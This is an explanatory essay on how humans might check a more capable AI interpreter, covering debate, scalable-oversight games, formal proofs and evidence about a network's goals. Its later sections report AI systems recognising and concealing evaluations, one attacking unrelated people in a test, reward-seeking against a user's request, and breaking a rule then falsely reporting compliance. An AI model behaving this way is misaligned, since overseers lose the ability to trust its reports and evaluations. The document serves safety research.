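Much of the early evidence for debate came from questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported gains in this setting for both human and model judges. But a judge who lacks the text may benefit just from hearing quotations. Checking an interpreter is usually a different problem, because the checker can have all the weights and activations and still not understand them.

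In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the judge see everything. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a critic as capable as the solver also agreed or disagreed with the solution. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the solver argued. The table gives the change in the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions.

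| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when there was a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single independent critique may be enough. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and programs and puzzles are easier to check than most explanations.

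People improved too, but not enough to be reliable checkers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, when guessing would give 50%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With several people's votes combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

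Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven models discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. A checker who wants a second opinion is therefore better off asking a different model than another copy of the same one.

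Persuasion is a particular danger when the checker has no view of their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had low confidence in their own answers, models were equally persuasive arguing for truths and falsehoods. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead. No opponent argued against the models in those conversations, but adding one may not remove the problem, as the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests.

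Debate may be more useful for training than for checking finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate were less likely to exploit weaknesses in their grading than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no known documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

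### As the gap widens

Engels and colleagues tested weaker models as overseers of stronger ones in four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify an impostor. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden fault in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a simulated AI system from escaping. In Debate, it judges which side is right. The researchers fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed at a gap of 400 Elo points with the best number of intermediate overseers.

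| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the estimate for debate represents almost no useful oversight, even though it looks much better than the others.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to checking for a deliberate falsehood, and in it greater capability helped attackers more than overseers. This was because more capable attackers wrote more backdoors that worked; they were no better at hiding the working ones. That is mildly encouraging, though the programs were short and the models were only following instructions to deceive. The exact percentages depend on these games and on models from 2025, so they are a poor forecast for checking explanations. The general pattern, that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap widens,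 is more likely to carry over.

### Chains of checkers

If an interpreter is too capable for people to check directly, they might instead check a system slightly more capable than themselves, which would check the next, and so on. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that current models are already capable and well aligned enough to monitor the next generation. Leike similarly expects that an automated alignment researcher's most urgent job would be to make its successor more aligned than itself.

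In Engels and colleagues' model, every link has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the total gap is 800 points, and that overseeing is the easier role, worth a 400-point advantage between equally capable systems. With equal steps, their formula gives these results:

| Links | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
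| 8 | 85% | 27% |

The chain helps a lot, but it still fails two times in three at best, and adding more links eventually makes it worse. Without the 400-point advantage, one link would succeed about 1% of the time and two links 0.8%, so a chain wouldn't help. Whether a chain helps therefore depends on whether checking is easier than deceiving, at each link and for the kind of claim being checked.

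Small error rates add up over a chain. If each link has a 1% chance of failing, a chain of ten links fails about 10% of the time. At 5% per link, a chain of ten fails 40% of the time, and a chain of 14 is more likely to fail than not.

This calculation treats the links as independent and every failure as final. An honest mistake might do less damage than this suggests, because a later, more capable checker could correct it. Deliberate deception could do more damage, because a dishonest third system that passes its check can approve a dishonest fourth, which can approve a dishonest fifth. All the later reports could then be favourable, however capable the systems that wrote them.

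Each checker in the chain therefore has to be honest, capable enough for its own step, and free of the blind spots of the system it checks. All the checkers also have to apply the same standard. If people ask for true explanations but the second system accepts any that predict activations well, every later link could work perfectly and still pass on false explanations. People can test any link directly with new planted cases, where they already know the answer, without relying on the links in between. But when they judge a claim whose answer they don't know, they again face the full gap in capability between themselves and the interpreter.

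## Machine-checked proofs about networks

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The code has 17 million lines, far too many for mathematicians to read. At one line a second for forty hours a week, it would take more than two years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

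If an interpretation could come with a proof like this, the capability gap would matter much less, because people would have to understand the statement that was proved but not the proof itself.

### Why nobody has to follow the proof

Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows by a fixed rule. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lecture 14* that this design suits AI-assisted mathematics, because people have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. The kernel can also check all of a very long proof, while a person could read only a sample of it.

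The two communities confirmed four things about Alpöge's code:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared what Alpöge had proved with the version in Mathlib.
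4. The proof is valid. The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Only the first of these takes any mathematical understanding. Programs did nearly all the rest.

The checking programs could also have faults. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in it, including in the kernel. Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that the set theory behind it is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, so Claude helped produce both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers. People don't have to take Claude's word for either, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof and other people's checkers also accepted the Riemann proof.

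In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised that work, mentions a fear that AI agents might exploit a bug in Lean instead of writing the proof. He hasn't yet seen one try this without being told to. A dishonest interpreter would have more reason to try, but it would need a bug that several independent programs share.

### The part people still have to read

A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Someone might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" when stating this in Lean. The statement would look right, but it would be false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

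That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the proof will still succeed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

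Some statements are also very long. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what is already in Mathlib. A recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable here, because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

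### A guaranteed accuracy for a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about neural networks. They chose a task that is easy to state formally: the network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. For each network $M$, they wanted to prove

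$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x, M(x))\big]\;\ge\; b$$

where $x$ is a random list, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the guaranteed accuracy.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and computes $b$, and a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. People can check the argument once and then run the program on all 151 networks. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

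The researchers built proofs that used more and more of their understanding of the network:

1. **Try everything.** There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding.
2. **Interpret the network.** From the weights, they found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the list 12, 50, 49, 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the answer is 50.
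3. **Skip cases.** Attention produces a weighted average, which let them prove that a network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler ones. For 10, 20, 60, 30, the simpler lists include 10, 10, 60, 30 and 20, 60, 20, 30. They have the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number.
4. **Simplify the network.** They replaced the full table of attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on a number's size. The proof then assumes that whatever the pattern leaves out does as much harm as possible.

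| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simpler lists only | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof, best version | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The gap in length would grow with longer lists. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many lists to try, but the second proof would need only about six times as much computation by the researchers' formula.

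The last two rows are good evidence that understanding improves a proof without making it longer. The refinement uses the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary with one of the inputs. Without the refinement, the proof adds up worst cases that could never occur on the same list. Networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely also tended to get higher guarantees from proofs of the same length.

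This way of scoring explanations is very hard to cheat. An interpreter could build a proof on the mistaken idea that the network favors small numbers, but the guaranteed accuracy would probably be close to zero and could never exceed the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a mechanism, with the bound measuring accuracy and the proof's length measuring simplicity. A checker needs both numbers, because a proof that tries every list gives a perfect bound without explaining anything.

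The theorem only covers accuracy, though. If the interpreter adds that "the network pays more attention to larger numbers", the checker has no proof of that claim. The claim would need its own theorem, which would be easy to state for this network.

### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs had a problem that gets worse with size. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Approximating the finished table with a simple pattern causes only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

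For example, suppose 10,000 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.01 or −0.01 to an answer. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. A proof that doesn't account for how the errors combine must allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

People also had to write each of these early proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a program could in principle generate them from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers with one set of features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer:

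$$\varepsilon_{l}\;\le\;K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $e_l$ is the error that layer adds, and $K_l$ is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the bound on the error after 30 layers is more than 10 million. On a storytelling model with 33 million weights, the method gave useful bounds for single layers but not for the whole network.

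Other recent work proves more limited claims. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how well sparse autoencoders match a network when someone rewords a sentence. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the most active features from ones about growing a pathogen culture to ones about workplace culture. A monitor that relied on those features would have let a dangerous request through. They used automated verification to find a number $\delta$ such that

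$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta$$

for every activation $h$ in a region around the original sentence. In words, no single number in the reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$.

The guarantees got weaker in later layers of GPT-2. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's limitations are at most only part of the reason. Training an autoencoder with verification in mind cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90% at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to survive rewording. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

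In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly extend findings about attention from one input to a small range of inputs around it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with guarantees in vision models. Such guarantees could rule out some honest mistakes about numbers, but they don't cover the words in an explanation, so a feature could have a perfect reconstruction and a false label.

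### Estimating without proving

One way to avoid this trouble is to drop the worst-case assumption. Nobody has proved that the 10,000 errors in the example are independent, but without a reason to think otherwise, 1 is a much better guess than 100. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to turn this kind of reasoning into a systematic method. Its researchers used to call the results "heuristic arguments" and now prefer "mechanistic estimates". A mechanistic estimate is a number, such as a network's accuracy, deduced from the network's structure without running it on examples. It isn't guaranteed to be correct.

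ARC compares these estimates with random sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARC's *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing if the method receives suitable advice about the network's structure.

The main hope is to catch rare failures. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including such a case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes ARC's plan to detect structure as training adds it to the network, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and then train the network to lower the estimate. This wouldn't require finding a catastrophic example first.

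The method already works on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the averages and correlations of the activations change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. But these networks are untrained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, handling trained networks, to be much harder.

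Even very small trained networks are difficult to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The center's researchers fully explained a network from this family that has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers. They divided the possible inputs into regions where the output follows a simple formula, checked each region, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

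They test whether an explanation is full by counting the surprising facts it uses, measured in bits. They regard it as full if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The explanation of this network used 14 one-bit facts about the signs and sizes of weights, 4 one-bit facts about which of two coefficients was larger, and two near-coincidences worth 11 bits each. They think the total of 40 bits plausibly meets the standard.

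They more or less understand a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They did find that some of the larger network's neurons keep track of the largest number so far, and others of the largest number with one position left out. From this they built a still larger network by hand that reaches 99%. But they could explain only five of the trained network's 16 neurons in this way, and could not use what they knew to estimate its accuracy well. The explanation "This neuron tracks the largest number so far" might do well on a detection test, so ARC's standard is far stricter than the usual scores. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

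ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by a certain margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The weaker principle, that estimates can match sampling, is still open. Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that finding explanations of neural networks may be practical, but puts the odds at less than 50–50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

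An estimate is also riskier than a proof for a weaker checker, because leaving something out of a heuristic argument can make the estimate wrong, while leaving something out of a proof can only weaken the guarantee. Suppose the interpreter knows that the 10,000 errors all have the same sign on one rare kind of input, and doesn't mention it. The estimate of 1 would still look reasonable, and ordinary tests would support it because they would almost never include that kind of input.

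### What a better prover could overcome

Proofs about current language models would have to be far more efficient than the ones for the four-number network. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check individually. Any useful proof would have to exploit a great deal of structure that nobody has found yet.

A superhuman interpreter might find it. AI systems already write proofs of more than ten million lines, and de Moura mentions one project with over 50 million. He also warns that the current way of running external kernels won't scale to the billion-line libraries some people are proposing, but that looks like an engineering problem.

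Greater ability wouldn't help if no short proof exists, which is possible if the errors cancel for no simple reason. Developers might then have to change the network. Ladner and Althoff's result with autoencoders suggests that training can make some guarantees much easier to obtain, and they recommend designing language models with verification in mind. It is too early to tell how much this would reduce performance.

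### What would the theorem be?

Suppose computing resources were no constraint and an interpreter offered a Lean proof that a network does not deceive its users. The checker would still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it captures that claim. According to Lean's reference manual, checking any theorem is meaningful only if its formal statement corresponds to the intended meaning. Gross and colleagues' method covers any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, such as outputting the largest of four numbers, but "does not deceive" has no such specification.

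A theorem about deception could be stated in terms of the network's own activations, for example that the network never asserts a sentence when its "false" feature is active. The proof would be about a direction in activation space, so the checker would still have to trust the interpreter's explanation that this direction stands for falsehood. Even if the explanation is right, the network could deceive someone with true sentences by leaving out the important one.

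Another approach is to let an AI system define the bad behaviour. Neyman and colleagues suggest a "catastrophe detector", for example a group of GPT-5 models that investigate an output and mark it 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. Since the detector is a program, "the detector marks fewer than one output in a billion as catastrophic" is a precise statement that someone could in principle prove or estimate. But the statement would also be true of a network that fooled the detector. If the network is more capable than the detector, the proof still relies on a less capable checker, which it was supposed to avoid.

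The statement would also have to specify the inputs. Gross and colleagues used random lists of numbers, each equally likely. Wu and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as other cases where people can define the inputs and the goal exactly. But nobody has a formal description of all the conversations a language model will have.

A more capable interpreter could propose a much better definition of deception than any person has written, perhaps thousands of lines long. The checker would still have to judge whether the definition was right, and a successful proof would not help, because a definition that misses some kinds of deception makes it easier to prove that a network does not deceive. In the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove. People could look for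 gaps in the definition themselves or have rival systems debate them, but they would then be relying on that search or debate rather than on proof.

Narrower claims are easier to formalise. The claim "this feature is active exactly when 'stop' follows 'don't' or 'won't'" is precise enough to prove or refute for every text up to a given length, and so is the claim that switching off a feature never changes certain outputs by more than a fixed amount. Many firing and causal claims could be stated this precisely, as could claims that a circuit performs a well-defined calculation. Claims about what a network wants can't be formalised, at least until people agree on what "wants" means in terms of weights and behaviour.

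## Whether humans could confirm a claim about what a network wants

Suppose an interpreter far more capable than any person studies a language model and reports, "This network wants high grades. It helps users only because that usually earns high grades." The developers want to know whether this is true before they release the model. They can't settle the question with a Lean proof, because nobody has a formal definition of "wants". Whether they could confirm the report another way depends partly on what they mean by the word.

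### Three meanings of "wants"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can treat a system as having beliefs and goals whenever this lets them predict its behaviour well, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. On this view, a chess program wants to win if assuming that it does helps people predict its moves, whatever its code looks like. To test a claim about what a network wants in this sense, a checker uses the claim to predict what the network will do in new cases, then compares the accuracy of those predictions with that of predictions by someone who hasn't read the claim.

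A goal claim can also be about an internal representation that drives choice. In this sense, a network wants high grades if some part of it tracks the grade each possible answer would get, and the network uses those grades to choose its answer. One of Dennett's examples shows how this differs from his own sense. A chess program might bring its queen out early so regularly that "it wants its queen out early" predicts its play well, even though nothing in the program represents that aim. A checker can test for such a representation by altering the part that tracks grades so that it gives a different answer the highest grade. If the claim is right, the network should switch to that answer.

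Developers usually care most about a network's dispositions, meaning what it would do in situations it has not yet encountered. For example, they want to know whether it would tamper with the grading if it could, and whether it would still help users if nobody graded it. A checker can stage a few of these situations, but has to infer how the network would behave in the others from the results or from what is known about its internals.

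A claim about what a network wants can be true in one sense and false in another. For example, a network might represent grades and pursue them whenever a task looks like its training, but do something quite different elsewhere. So people can't check the interpreter's report until it specifies what they should expect to see if it is true.

### The pessimistic argument

Someone who doubts that people could confirm such a report might argue as follows:

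1. The claim reaches beyond any test that people can run.
2. Rival claims fit all the evidence that people have.
3. Only the interpreter can tell the rivals apart.
4. Nobody can check the interpreter's report independently.
5. So people can decide to trust the claim, but they can't confirm it.

It is more useful to ask whether people could gather evidence that makes the claim much more probable than to ask whether they could prove it. The first premise alone is nearly enough to rule out proof, but requiring proof would also rule out confirming most of science.

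### Tests that the network recognises

A claim about a network's goals covers situations that nobody has tested, as does the claim that a bridge will carry next year's lorries. Engineers accept the claim about the bridge because next year's lorries will be much like this year's, and because a bridge doesn't behave differently during an inspection. The same reasoning would work for a network that behaved the same way in tests as in real situations.

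Recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before release. In 96% of episodes in one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

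A network can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, so the figure doesn't make 96% of the results worthless. Even if it did, the other 4% could be informative. In 200 tests, there would be eight that the network thought were real. If it misbehaved in every situation it thought was real, those eight tests would reveal it. But if it misbehaved in only one such situation in fifty, it would pass all eight about 85% of the time.

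Noticing a test matters most if it changes the network's behaviour, since a network that noticed every test but behaved the same anyway would be easy to evaluate. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The audit gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

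A checker also can't assume that a network hasn't noticed a test just because the network doesn't mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72% and 11%. Models can also do more than before without writing out their working. 凤凰网 reports that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, when the previous limit was about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

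Testers can respond by altering the network's activations to make it less likely to classify its situation as a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering of this kind worked better than complex methods. If the network still behaves well, that is better evidence than an ordinary pass, but it isn't conclusive, because steering can put a network into a state that no real situation would produce.

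### Why most good behaviour is no evidence either way

A network that wants users to be helped and one that wants high grades will behave the same way wherever graders judge correctly. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the grader knows it is Canberra, a network with either goal has reason to answer "Canberra".

Let $H$ be the claim that the network wants users helped, $G$ the claim that it wants high grades, and $E$ what it did. By Bayes' rule,

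$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid G)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one claim over the other. Both claims predict the same answer to the Canberra question with the same probability, so the ratio is 1, and asking more questions like it would not change the odds.

The obvious response is to look for cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour. But some rival accounts of an agent's goals never lead to different behaviour at all. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this while studying how a machine could infer people's preferences from what they do. They describe an agent with two components. A *reward* $R$ gives a value to every action in every situation, and a *planner* $p$ turns the reward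 into a *policy* $\pi$, which fixes what the agent does in each situation. A planner and a reward fit the agent if

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Any reward can fit any policy if the planner, which turns the reward into behavior, is strange enough. The table applies this result to a network that usually helps users but makes mistakes.

| What the planner does | What the network "wants" |
|---|---|
| Pursues the reward with some mistakes | Users helped |
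| Does the exact reverse of that | Users harmed |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what it does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly what it does |
| Ignores the reward | Nothing |

People would normally dismiss most of these as contrived and choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward. The last three rows turn out to be about as simple as any account that fits. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it just reverses both components. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

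$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

Checkers can't distinguish a network that tries to help and sometimes fails from one that wants to do harm but chooses actions that work against that goal just by preferring the simpler account. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex than the strange ones.

They assume that the observer already knows everything the agent would do, so more behavioural tests would not help. But they also assume that the observer sees only behaviour, and someone who can alter a network's activations has more evidence than that. For example, if changing the part that tracks grades changes the network's choices, the network isn't ignoring grades.

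The reversed account is harder to rule out. A network that tracks grades and picks the highest works just like one that tracks the opposite of grades and picks the lowest. Both accounts predict the same behaviour for this network, so a checker who only wants to predict it can ignore the difference. But their predictions could differ for a successor. If training made the planner better at pursuing its reward, the ordinary account would predict fewer harmful mistakes and the reversed one much more harm. Developers could compare the planner before and after that training, although the training might also have changed its goal.

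People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which people could not have learned from behaviour alone. For example, people assume that someone who loses at chess was probably trying to win. These assumptions may be much less reliable when applied to a network, so agreement among human observers about its goal would be weaker evidence than agreement about a person's.

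### A dispute about real behaviour

Evaluators have already disagreed about how to explain the behavior of real models. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could have been better training or greater awareness of being tested.

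The attack itself also had two obvious possible explanations: Mythos 5 was willing to harm real people, or it believed that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

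An innocent mistake is a less convincing explanation because the model's own answers were sometimes correct. But this doesn't settle what the model wants. It might not have applied what it knew during the task, or it might have been looking for an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. This is sensible because a checker who accepted the excuse every time would learn nothing from a simulated test.

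### Cases where the graders are wrong

To tell a network that wants users helped from one that wants high grades, a checker needs cases in which the graders reward the wrong answer. Suppose graders tend to prefer a confident but false answer to a certain kind of medical question. A network that wants users helped might give the true answer 90% of the time, while one that wants high grades might give it 30% of the time. Each true answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, which triples the odds that the network wants users helped rather than high grades. Ten true answers in a row multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, if the cases are independent.

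The calculation works only if the checker knows which answers are true. A checker who made the same mistake as the graders would score all ten true answers as false. A false answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, so this checker would conclude that the network wants high grades, with each true answer multiplying the odds by 7 and all ten multiplying them by about 280 million.

A checker who is only sometimes right gets weaker evidence. If $c$ is the chance that the checker judges an answer correctly, an answer that looks true has a likelihood ratio of

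$$\frac{0.9c+0.1(1-c)}{0.3c+0.7(1-c)}$$

This is 3 when $c$ is 1, about 1.9 when $c$ is 0.8, and 1 when the checker is guessing. The pessimist's third premise is therefore most plausible for questions so hard that no person knows the answer. For these, the interpreter alone may be able to recognise a separating case.

But people don't need to use the hardest questions. They can give graders less information than the checker has, for example by letting only the checker run a piece of code. They can also ask graders to judge forecasts whose outcomes will be known later. The interpreter can suggest cases too, because checking that graders are wrong about a particular question may be much easier than finding such a question. If the interpreter might be dishonest, a rival should also suggest cases.

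A test of whether a network wants high grades or wants to help users works only if the network knows both the right answer and how the graders will err. Otherwise, a network that wants high grades may give the true answer because it expects graders to like it, and one that wants to help users may give a false answer by mistake. Results on easy questions also don't show whether the network behaves the same way on hard ones, where it may have learned that nobody can catch it.

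Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two cases that anyone can judge. In one, a checker only needs to know which numbers are even. A reward for even numbers led Opus 4.6 to ignore a request for an odd one. It never mentioned the reward, and it always gave an odd number when the prompt contained no reward.

The network may have done this because it wanted the reward, or because it read the reward as an instruction from the developer that overrode the user's request. The autoencoder's explanations suggest that the network suspected an alignment test, which might also have influenced its choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the behaviour on this prompt brittle, so it is weak evidence of a general goal.

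The other case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, in a task that prohibited macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The explanations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader. A network that wanted users helped might break the rule to get a better result, but it would have little reason to add a false statement. The model may still have been careless, for example by writing the line first and then forgetting about it. Many similar cases would be much harder to explain as carelessness.

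### An interpreter that answers as people would

A checker who can't find enough of these cases might have to trust the interpreter. Training an interpreter to give answers that people judge correct leads to much the same problem as training a network with graders. The interpreter might learn to report whatever people would believe instead of the truth.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A second system uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking results, but some actions would produce those results by tampering with the cameras. In the standard example, the cameras show a diamond in a vault, and a thief could steal the diamond and leave a false picture of it. The model may represent the theft internally even though the picture looks fine.

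People would like to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they already know the answer. Two quite different reporters would get a perfect score on those cases:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what the cameras show and gives the answer that a person who saw the pictures would give.

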